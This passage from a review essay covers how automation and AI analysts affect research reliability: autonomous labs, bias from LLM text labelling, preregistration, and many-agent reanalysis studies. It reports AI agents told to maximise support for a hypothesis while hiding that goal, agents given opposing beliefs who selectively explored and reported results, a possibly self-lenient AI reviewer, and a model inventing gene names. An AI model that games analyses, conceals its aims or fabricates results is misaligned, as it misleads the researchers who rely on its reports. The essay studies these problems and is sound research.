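The lab planned and ran 353 syntheses, mostly without people, and obtained 36 of its targets, nearly two-thirds, on the corrected count. Recipes learned from the literature produced 30 of these. The program that planned further attempts produced the other six, none of which had formed at all with the first recipes. Disorder doesn't affect these results much, because the lab has to choose ingredients and a temperature whether or not the metal atoms end up ordered. The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly treats automated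 synthesis as supported and the identifications and novelty claims as limited by the correction.

The evidence for autonomous identification is weaker. The software agreed with the later manual analysis in 36 of 40 reported successes, but people had already intervened in the original work whenever the automated refinement gave a poor fit. The A-Lab is still running, at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). At that speed, checking each product by hand could easily become the slowest step.

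Other teams have made the same mistake since. MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures, proposed TaCr₂O₆ as a new compound, and its developers reported making a disordered version. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, refitted their scan and found that it matched a tantalum chromium oxide described in the early 1970s. That compound was in the database the developers had used to check for novelty.

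The composition also depended on the developers' assumption that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible. The fit compensated by changing the proportions of the two metals. When Juelsholt allowed realistic vibration, tantalum's share of the metal sites rose from 33% to 43%, closer to the 50% in the old compound. He cautions that his figure could be off because it needed a correction for an instrument whose details the developers had not described.

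Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, applied a stricter standard to 34 compounds from the Materials Project and two similar databases. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three compounds met both conditions. Ten targets formed disordered relatives of the predicted structure, and most of the rest separated into other compounds or gave patterns that the team could not resolve. The team found only in a later search that three more were already in the literature. One of these, YSnCu, was in the ICSD even though the Materials Project labelled it "theoretical", the label the A-Lab had relied on.

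These were mostly metallic compounds that the team made by melting the elements together, so the success rate is weak evidence about the A-Lab's oxides and phosphates. For each target, the team also reports the probability of disorder that an existing model predicts from the chemical formula alone. This probability was 20% or lower for all three new compounds and above 50% for nine of the ten disordered ones. However, several targets with a predicted probability of 3% or less still failed to form.

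## Conclusions drawn from text labelled by language models

In the cancer study and at the A-Lab, the problems arose when software turned raw measurements into data. Researchers who study text now often use a language model to turn it into data. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. She asks a model to label thousands of sentences as left-wing or right-wing, then runs a regression to test whether the share of right-wing labels differs between the parties.

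The model and its prompt are the researcher's measuring instrument, and she can change either by editing a line of code. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on labelling text with language models. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, and 48 of the 85 did not address validating the model.

### Swapping the model

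Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, repeated two published studies with eight language models in place of the original human labellers and left the rest of the analysis unchanged. The first was a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 American schoolchildren. When human graders scored the children's essays, the lessons had an effect size of 0.44. Scores from each of the eight models also gave a significant positive effect, but a smaller one, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35.

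The second study had found that Russian state television linked officials to good economic news more often than to bad, by about 24 percentage points. Some models reproduced this, but two of the eight produced the opposite result. Changing the model can therefore reverse the second finding, although the direction of the first is robust to that choice.

Choosing the model that agrees best with people may not give the result closest to the original. In the essay study, the model whose scores correlated most strongly with the human grades gave a modest effect, while one with a weaker correlation came closest to the original effect of 0.44.

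### How often the conclusion is wrong

Baumann and colleagues measured the problem on a much larger scale, using 37 labelling tasks that already had human labels, such as identifying political ideology, misinformation or humour. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another.

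They tested every hypothesis once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, using the usual 0.05 cutoff. A conclusion from the model's labels counted as wrong in three cases:

- False positive: it showed a significant difference where the human labels did not.
- Missed difference: it showed no significant difference where the human labels did.
- Reversed difference: both were significant, but in opposite directions.

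The overall error rate is half the sum of the three rates, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels.

| Model | False positives | Missed | Reversed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |

The number in each Llama model's name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Drawing conclusions at random would give an overall error rate of about 62%. The larger models missed and reversed fewer real differences than the smallest model, but they produced as many false positives. Perfect labels would have produced no false positives, because both regressions used the same texts. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

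Errors were most common near the significance threshold. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the false-positive rate approached 70%. Some of this follows from using a fixed cutoff, since a few changed labels can move a p-value from 0.06 to 0.04 without changing the evidence much. But errors were also common far from the threshold, where that explanation is weaker.

High labelling accuracy didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on F1, a standard accuracy measure, and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

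### Accident and design

These error rates estimate how often an honest researcher who picks one reasonable model and prompt will reach a wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from such choices, whether intended or not.

A researcher who wants a particular answer can try every combination and keep the one that gives it. There were at least 90 combinations for each task. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination produced a significant difference. For those with a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. Even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false positive for 70% of the hypotheses with no difference.

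This is p-hacking at an earlier stage, because the researcher selects the data instead of the statistical test. Rerunning the published code would not reveal it.

### How a small bias becomes a significant result

Suppose two groups of 1,000 social media posts, A and B, each contain 200 hostile posts. A model labels all the hostile posts correctly, but it also mislabels 2% of the 800 harmless posts in group A as hostile and 7% of those in group B, perhaps because the posts in group B contain more slang.

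- Group A: 200 + 16 = 216 hostile labels, or 21.6%.
- Group B: 200 + 56 = 256 hostile labels, or 25.6%.

The model has labelled 96.4% of the posts correctly. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the groups would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.236 × 0.764 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.019,

where 0.236 is the share of hostile labels across both groups. The measured difference of 0.04 is 2.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.035. The researcher would report that group B is significantly more hostile, although the groups are equally hostile.

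Collecting more posts makes this worse. With the same error rates, the results would be:

| Posts per group | Measured difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 points | 6.0 points | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 1.9 points | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 0.6 points | below 0.0000000001 |

A larger sample reduces the random noise but leaves the bias at 4 points, so the false result looks more certain as the sample grows. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the general case for two groups of equal size. If a model scores one group too high by δ/2 on average and the other too low by δ/2, its errors cancel overall, but the estimated difference between the groups shifts by δ, regardless of sample size.

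The damage therefore depends on whether the errors are related to the variable under study. If the model had produced false positives at the same rate in both groups, it would not have created a difference between them. Random errors usually shrink real differences. Yang and Wang simulated a drug that raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0. A labeller that was 85% accurate and made random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two labellers that were about 94% accurate gave worse estimates, 0.37 and 1.43, because they missed more side effects in one treatment group than in the other.

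Recent models can still label a text using facts it does not contain. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three models short texts about a named person and told them to use only what the text said. When a text did not mention the person's occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied a celebrity's real occupation 17 percentage points more often if the text used the celebrity's name than if it used an invented one. A study comparing famous people with unknown ones could therefore find a difference even if the texts were identical except for the names. Checking the labels against an encyclopedia would not reveal these errors, since nearly all of the unsupported labels were true of the celebrity. Replacing the names with a placeholder removed the effect.

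### Human labels and corrections

The simplest remedy is to analyse only a random sample of the texts, labelled by people, and leave out the model's labels. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, 100 human labels alone gave a false-positive rate of around 10%. Adding the model's uncorrected labels for the remaining texts raised the rate to 30–38%.

But a small sample can detect only large differences. In the hostility example, 50 human labels per group would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points at the 95% confidence level.

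Statistical corrections use the human labels to estimate the model's errors and subtract them. If people labelled 50 random posts from each group, they would find, on average, that the model overstated hostility by 1.6 points in group A and 5.6 points in group B. Subtracting these errors brings both groups back to 20%. But 50 posts give only a rough estimate of the model's errors, so the corrected difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 3.5 points if all 2,000 labels were correct. After the correction, researchers would usually miss a real difference of 5 points.

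Baumann and colleagues tested two such methods. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) corrects the model's labels with human labels from a sample whose selection probabilities are known. Confidence-driven inference (CDI) has people label more of the texts that the model probably got wrong and adjusts for the uneven sampling. With 100 human labels, CDI brought the false-positive rate down to the intended 5%. However, the corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction.

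With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model. Corrections can still help, though less when the model labels poorly. In the hostility example, the correction halves the margin because the model is accurate.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) reports more favourable results for DSL, which brought estimates to within about 0.02 of those from human labels, including in a study where the choice of model had reversed the estimate's sign. When the human sample was small, though, the estimates could be too imprecise to reach significance. For projects without reliable human labels, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction based on several imperfect labellers.

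People also make labelling errors. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as the truth, which favours the human-only method because any subsample of those labels is then error-free by definition. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question that assumption in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. The three, all doctoral students, labelled texts from 14 political science studies, as did 13 language models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement with each other averaged 0.61 on the more reliable tasks. For all but the oldest model, agreement with the students was between 0.47 and 0.64.

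Models also tended to disagree about the same texts that people disagreed about, which suggests that some texts have no single correct label. Nakamura and colleagues propose accounting for these texts by reporting results as a range. If 200 of 1,000 posts are clearly hostile and another 50 are ambiguous, the hostile share is between 20% and 25%.

Good agreement with human labellers doesn't rule out a harmful bias. The model in the hostility example made only 72 errors in 2,000 posts, too few to lower an agreement score much, but 56 of them were in group B.

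### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Even with a correction, a researcher can try 20 prompts and report the best result. The usual safeguard is preregistration, publicly committing to an analysis before seeing the data. It works poorly here because anyone can run the texts through an existing model in private, then register the prompt that worked best.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this:

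1. The researcher develops the prompt and analysis on current models.
2. She registers the prompt, settings, statistical tests and rules for invalid answers, along with precise criteria for which future models qualify.
3. She waits for the first qualifying model to come out.
4. She runs the registered analysis on that model and reports the result.

The researcher cannot tune the prompt to an unreleased model. The protocol works to the extent that a prompt that produces a false result on one model does not produce one on the next.

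Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. In one, models had to say whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, though the team could presume that people had written them all. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days. The second day was lower in about half the pairs. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted it as a "hack" if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

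In the review task, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the next model released, as did 32 of 44 in the diary task. The team also followed its own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven combinations had produced a hack on the model released just before the registration, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20.

The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks because a rate of 53% on 100 pairs could easily arise by chance. Thomas and colleagues note that statistical significance would require 59%. Only two of the 44 hacks reached that level. A labeller that flipped a coin for each pair would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so its hacks would fail to recur in about 69% of second attempts, close to the observed rate of 73%. The experiment therefore shows that small, lucky results often disappear on the next model, but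 it provides little evidence about whether a prompt with a strong bias would also fail.

The protocol did not seem to hide real effects. When the team resampled the diaries to create a true difference, the next model confirmed it about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. The wait for the next model was also short, with a median of about ten days from a randomly chosen registration date.

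Waiting for a newer model without registering offers little protection, since four of the six models released after the registration still allowed at least one hack. A researcher could also register many prompts privately and report only the successful one, although registries try to limit this by blocking near-duplicates or making registrations public after a delay.

The protocol cannot remove a bias that successive models share. If the next model also mislabels group B's slang as hostile, its labels will appear to confirm the false difference. The protocol also does not provide new texts. If the existing texts contain a chance difference between the groups, an accurate new model will find it again, and the researcher can still choose her sample and variables to exploit it. Human labels on a random sample from each group could reveal the shared bias, but detecting the chance difference would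 require texts she had not already analysed.

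## Many AI analysts given one dataset

In the labelling studies, the statistical analysis stayed the same and the data changed. Other researchers have instead given many analysts the same dataset and question and compared their answers.

The first many-analyst studies used human analysts. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and all the referees they had encountered in their careers. Twenty of the 29 teams found that dark-skinned players received significantly more red cards. The odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The teams used 21 different sets of control variables. Their expertise, their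 prior beliefs and other analysts' ratings of their work explained little of the spread. In a later study of immigration and support for welfare, 73 teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect.

The football question was also imprecise. An analyst testing for referee bias should adjust for playing position, because defenders may commit more serious fouls than wingers, but one who only wants to know which players get more red cards should not.

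One dataset could be unusual, so Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people independently reanalyse the data behind it. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result, defined as an effect within 0.05 standard deviations (Cohen's d) of the original. This is a tight tolerance, equivalent to a third of a centimetre in the footballers' heights. With a tolerance four times as wide, the figure rose to 57%. Conclusions held up better than effect sizes. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

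### Nearly 5,000 automated analyses

Studies that give one dataset to many human teams take months to organise. Bertran and colleagues replaced the teams with AI analysts and ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the football data, with a fixed estimand for each dataset.

| Data | Hypothesis | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Football | Dark-skinned players are more likely to get red cards | Adjusted difference in the probability of a red card |
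| A randomised trial with programmers | AI assistance makes coding tasks take longer | Ratio of typical task times with and without AI |
| US election surveys | People who watch more TV news show a tighter link between their declared ideology and their policy views | Standardised regression coefficient for TV news |

The four models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models from Alibaba. Each worked under five prompts. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as probably true. The fourth asked for an exhaustive search, within conventional practice, for specifications that supported the hypothesis. The fifth added that maximising the evidence was the agent's main goal and that the report must not mention this.

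An AI reviewer, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each run to check for invented results, wrong estimands and missing measures of uncertainty. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%. It rejected between 21% and 23% of runs with the neutral, sceptical and enthusiastic prompts, but 53% and 57% with the two prompts that asked for support.

The runs that passed still produced different results. On the election surveys, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The agents chose different numbers of control variables, different types of regression and different ways of calculating standard errors, and only some combined several election years.

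The prompt also affected the conclusions. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most confirmation-seeking prompt than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 points on the programmers' trial. Results under the sceptical and enthusiastic prompts differed only modestly, so telling an agent that its user expects an effect is much less of a problem than ordering it to find one.

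Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the prompts but didn't close it. Even with the most aggressive prompt, 43% of runs passed. Some of those agents may have ignored the instruction to search, but the remaining gap suggests that many did not. The reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected 18% of that model's runs, against 26% to 48% for the other three models. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but the design can't rule out that the reviewer was lenient toward its own model. In fewer than 1% of runs, the agent's verdict contradicted the direction of its own estimate. The reviewer did not reliably catch these errors, and Bertran and colleagues corrected them with a rule that compared the signs.

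### Dollars or shares

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trades and quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and let them choose what to measure. The data had more than 7 billion rows. One hundred agents used the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used Opus 4.6. Each worked in isolation, because in trial runs some agents had looked at the others' output.

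The agents had to determine whether six features of the market had changed between 2015 and 2024. The spread in this table is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the agents' estimates.

| Feature | Median trend (% a year) | Spread (points) | Most influential choice | Variation it explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread (gap between best buying and selling prices) | −6.2 | 0.4 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
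| Volatility within the day | 3.1 | 0.5 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | −0.1 | 2.4 | Signed or absolute values | 17% |
| Realised spread (dealers' gross profit per trade) | 4.8 | 5.3 | Weight given to each trade | 14% |
| Price impact (how far trades move prices) | −10.3 | 10.3 | Measure of impact | 62% |
| Trading volume | 5.8 | 10.7 | Dollars or shares | 95% |

For volume, the prompt asked only whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6% a year.

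Both answers are correct, because dollar volume is shares traded multiplied by price, and SPY's price at least doubled over the period. Suppose investors trade 100 million shares a day at $200 each, and ten years later they trade 70 million at $400. The number of shares has fallen by 30%, while their value has risen by 40%, from $20 billion to $28 billion. Agents that chose the same measure barely disagreed, with an interquartile range of 0.25 points for dollars and 0.11 for shares.

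The median trend in market efficiency also changed sign depending on the measure agents chose. In an efficient market, a price change in one minute does not help predict the next, so the correlation between successive changes is zero. Some agents tracked this correlation, and others tracked its distance from zero. The median trend was −0.6% a year for the first group and +1.6% for the second. These opposite signs can be consistent. For example, if the correlation moved from −0.02 to −0.04, it would fall while its distance from zero doubled, and both changes would mean that the market had become less efficient.

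A precise question helped the agents agree. The prompt defined the quoted spread, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen at nearly the same rate. The prompt also described the realised spread but left open how to weight large and small trades. The agents chose different weightings, so they disagreed widely about that measure.

The choice of measure depended heavily on the model. Opus agents chose dollar volume 80% of the time, while Sonnet agents split evenly. *When AI Analysts Disagree*, a follow-up by the same researchers (Gao and Xiao, 2026), repeated the task with 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex, and 34 of them used share volume. A majority vote among the Claude agents would therefore have favoured dollar volume, and so a rise, while a vote among the Codex agents would have favoured share volume, which fell according to the Claude agents' figures.

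All the Claude agents also estimated trends by fitting a straight line through the data or its logarithm. In a similar study with 164 human teams, 58% used relative changes from one period to the next, but none of the agents did. The instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have encouraged the agents to fit a line. Still, when agents favor the same method, the spread of their results can understate how much the answer depends on method.

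### Written reviews and top-rated papers

Gao and Xiao then tested whether feedback would reduce the disagreement among the agents. Two AI reviewers, one Sonnet and one Opus, scored each report and wrote detailed comments, and the agent revised its work. In response, 42% of agents changed a measure, but the disagreement stayed almost the same. On the volume question, the interquartile range was 10.69 points both before and after the reviews, with 41% of agents moving towards the overall median and 40% moving away from it.

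Each agent had received different criticisms, so their changes had no common direction. A reviewer also can't settle whether "volume" means dollars or shares if whoever asked the question hasn't decided.

In the last round, every agent saw the five reports with the highest review scores. Four of the five measured price impact from individual trades. The share of agents using that measure rose from 56% to 99%, and the interquartile range fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. On its own, this convergence could mean that the agents learned from better work.

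The volume question makes that explanation harder to believe. Two of the top reports measured volume in shares, two in dollars and one in number of trades. After reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 agents kept their original measure. If the reports had made a convincing case for shares, the agents already using shares should have kept using them. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the reports without judging whether the other measure was better.

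The pattern fits imitation but doesn't prove it, since an agent shown top-rated work and invited to revise may assume it is supposed to change something. In either case, the later agreement is poor evidence that a method is right, because all the agents had read the same five reports. The AI reviewers had chosen those reports, so the reviewers' preferences could have spread to all of the agents.

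Copying did not always produce agreement. After seeing the top reports, 96% of agents adjusted their volatility estimates for the unusual years 2020 and 2022, up from 1%. The interquartile range of the estimates grew from 0.54 to 0.96 points because the adjustment affected raw values and logarithms differently. For volume, estimates within each camp became almost identical, but the gap between the camps did not narrow.

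### Different answers from the same prompt

A single model can also produce different results when given the same task more than once. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models 12 years of records on public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to write code to combine the files, identify people who had been reappointed, and test whether the reappointment rate was related to the number of appointments an organisation made. Each model ran ten times at every combination of two task presentations and four temperatures, for 480 runs in all.

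Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most likely word, but tiny rounding differences on the provider's computers can change the result when two words are almost equally likely, and one different word early in a program can change the rest of it. Even at temperature zero, repeated runs sometimes led to different conclusions. Most matched a human analyst's finding of no significant relationship, but a small number crossed the threshold for significance.

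The differences arose mainly in how the models prepared the data. For example, when two records tied for the earliest date, the sorting method determined which one counted as the original appointment. Some scripts kept rows with no organisation name and others dropped them. Readers of a published regression table rarely see choices like these. However, the models wrote their code without seeing any output, so agents that can inspect and correct their work might behave differently.

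Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times and looking at the distribution of results. This will expose an unstable answer, but results that are similar across runs can still be wrong.

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, tested this on a task with a known answer. She gave three models a table of gene statistics and asked them to select genes by false discovery rate, a significance measure adjusted for testing many genes at once. A short program can make this selection exactly. Each model repeated each task ten times, and she compared its lists with the correct one using the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either. The index is 1 when the lists are identical and 0 when they share no genes.

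| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes at or below the 0.05 cutoff | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Genes between 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the last of these tasks, each of the three models returned the same list in all ten runs. GPT-5.2 scored 0.14, which is the score for two lists of 20 genes that share only five. Its ten identical answers would have looked reliable to anyone who didn't have the correct list.

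In a separate ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that did not appear in the table. It failed so completely, even on the simple cutoff, that the problem may have been how it received the table. Riasat, however, treats the invented names as a systematic failure of the model. Her study used only one dataset, so the scores are weak evidence of how these models compare in general.

Prompt wording also changed some results. Two prompts asked for the same kind of ranking, but one emphasized statistical significance more and the other effect size. Gemini's two lists had a Jaccard index of only 0.08, while Claude's were identical. Some change is reasonable, since the two criteria can rank genes differently.

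*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a smaller audit, found a similar gap between stability and accuracy on a different task, extracting the structure of written prompts. About one in five elements that models presented as copied from a prompt had no match in that prompt's annotations. The more stable of two Mistral models was also the less accurate.

### Mistakes, loose questions and real uncertainty

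Some of the disagreement comes from errors. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, the reviewer rejected 23% of runs with the neutral prompt. If the reviewer was right, this is a rough estimate of how often those 2025 models went wrong in ordinary use. More careful checking should reduce this part of the disagreement.

Vaguely worded questions account for much of the remaining disagreement, and for nearly all of it in the case of trading volume. Specifying whether volume means dollars or shares would fix that. Averaging the dollar and share results would be misleading, because the average would describe neither quantity.

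Bertran and colleagues also tested how much disagreement remains once the analytic choices are written down. They gave AI analysts one human team's documented specification from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's original figure, and the choices that the team's report had left open did not change the conclusion. This test could not establish whether the specification was the right one, which was what the 29 teams had disagreed about.

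The election survey results are harder to explain. The sign of the estimate still varied even though the estimand was fixed and the AI reviewer had removed the runs it considered unsound. Some of this variation may exist because the estimand left each agent to decide how to handle survey weights and which elections to include. The rest is real uncertainty, where competent analysts have no agreed way to choose and the data don't settle the question. Nobody has measured how large each part is.

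Standard errors do not include any of this variation, so a reader with a single report would not see it. In the stock-market experiment, the interquartile range across agents was 0.6 to 15 times the standard error the median agent reported, and more than three times for four of the six questions.

Gao and Xiao argue that the variation is worth keeping. Models learn from a research literature that measures the same concept in several ways, so differences between runs may reflect an existing disagreement among researchers. If developers trained a model always to choose dollars, its answers would look more certain without any new evidence. This is a good reason to record which measures the agents choose, but the share of agents choosing a measure is not the probability that it is the right one. Sixty per cent of the Claude agents chose dollars, compared with 3% of the Codex agents.

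### Listing the choices in advance

In their follow-up, Gao and Xiao stopped sampling analysts and had agents build a multiverse directly. For each published paper, one agent first reproduces the main result and another lists the choices an analyst could have made. Before anyone has seen an estimate, a separate agent rates each option valid, questionable or invalid and decides how to test for significance. Other agents run the remaining combinations and check the code. In one case the check caught an invalid procedure that an agent had labelled a randomisation test.

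They applied this to ten papers from a management journal, five drawn at random and five chosen in other ways. The agents reproduced the main result of every paper and ran 1,755 specifications, at a median cost of $56 per paper. A result "survived" in a specification if it kept its published direction and had a p-value below 0.05. The direction usually held, but significance often did not. The highest survival rate was 78%, for one of two outcomes in a single paper, and in two papers the result survived in no specification. Five of the ten papers had claimed a kind of robustness that their own data did not support.

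A low survival rate can have different causes. In one paper, 95% of specifications kept the published direction but only 3% also reached significance, mainly because of how the paper had calculated its standard errors. Suppose ten cities adopt a new rule, and a study compares 5,000 shops there with shops elsewhere. Shops in the same city share wages, weather and competitors, so they don't provide 5,000 independent tests of the rule. Treating them as if they did makes the standard error too small. The agent that rated the options judged the paper's finer-grained method invalid and required standard errors at the level where the treatment was assigned (the city, in this example).

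If that judgement is correct, the paper contains a mistake and its 3% doesn't measure uncertainty among reasonable analysts, but if it is wrong, the agent largely caused the low survival rate. Gao and Xiao warn against treating the results as automated verdicts. They have kept the papers' names and the full assessments confidential to protect the original authors, so outside statisticians cannot check whether the judgement is correct.

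## AI analysts given opposing beliefs

When Bertran and colleagues told agents that a hypothesis was probably true or probably false, the results changed only modestly. Miao and colleagues got a larger effect by giving agents a belief about the subject itself, such as that immigration laws should be tougher, and asking each agent to pick one result out of 100. They mainly compared the agents with human researchers who had analysed the same question.

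### Researchers with views on immigration

The human data come from the immigration study that Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke published in 2022, in which 73 teams disagreed about the direction of the effect. Every team received the same data from the International Social Survey Programme, which asks people in many countries whether the government should provide things like jobs, health care and housing. The teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for these policies. Before they began, team members also said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

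Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, compared those answers with the results of 71 teams, which had estimated 1,253 models. A positive estimate means more immigration goes with more support for social policy. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were significantly negative and 3.7% significantly positive. Of the pro-immigration teams' estimates, 2.8% were significantly negative and 5.9% significantly positive.

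The 2022 paper concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. Borjas and Breznau attribute their different conclusion to the earlier paper's regression, which compared teams while holding their specifications fixed. If opponents of immigration tend to choose a measure that gives negative estimates, comparing only teams that chose the same measure hides the effect of their views. Borjas and Breznau found that combinations of five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the two camps' estimates.

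Borjas and Breznau's own finding may be brittle. The raw gap is small, and it became large and significant only after they adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers but found a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. Either correcting the error or returning to the 2022 paper's outcome measure and weights made the effect of ideology statistically insignificant. Borjas and Breznau have replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*.

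### Twenty agents for each belief

Miao and colleagues used four questions on which published research disagrees:

| Question | Opposing beliefs |
|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? | It reduces support / it does not, and may increase it |
| Does coffee affect health? | It harms / it benefits |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | It does / it does not |
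| Does the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | It does / it does not |

Each agent's instructions included one short paragraph stating its belief. The anti-immigration agent, for example, was told that it wanted much tougher laws and thought the evidence generally showed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. Every agent was also told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result.

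The 160 agents, 20 given each belief, ran on Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6. On the immigration question, the pro-immigration agents tended to report positive effects and the anti-immigration agents negative ones. The average gap between the two groups was 0.020, or 2 percentage points of support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. Among 42 human teams the gap was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by whether they expected the hypothesis to be true, not by their views on immigration law, so the dispute over Borjas and Breznau's result may not apply to this figure.

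The agents' results also looked far more certain than the human teams' results. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about −2 count as statistically significant. The average Z differed by 5.7 between the two sets of agents and by 0.6 between the two sets of human teams.

Opposing beliefs also produced gaps on the other three questions. On immigration, the gap persisted when Miao and colleagues switched to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and when they fixed the estimand so that every agent had to use the same measures of immigration and welfare support.

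They also made null data by shuffling the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year. The two sets of agents still differed by 0.008, a gap that on shuffled data can only come from the agents' choices. It was 40% as large as the gap on the real data, where the agents' choices could affect the result more because different measures of immigration gave effects in different directions.

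### How the gap opened

In the first round of ten models, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. Their averages then diverged as each agent used earlier results to decide what to try next. The single result each agent finally reported fitted its assigned belief better than its tenth-round average did. Miao and colleagues call the divergence over rounds exploration and the choice of which result to report selection, and both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

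In one example of exploration from the agents' notes, two agents ran simple regressions and found small negative effects of immigration. The anti-immigration agent recorded these as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the result, and decided to compare each country with itself over time. That adjustment is reasonable, but an agent that makes it only when the first result contradicts its assigned belief will end up with biased results.

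The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Some models used the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad), and others used the flow, such as net arrivals in a given period. With other choices held constant, a stock measure cut the odds of a positive estimate by 89%, while a flow measure multiplied them by 5.3. The odds of using a flow measure were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

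The prompt probably strengthened this drift. Every round began with an instruction for the agents to recall their perspective on the question, so each agent received ten reminders of its assigned belief.

### Reviewers who saw only the chosen analysis

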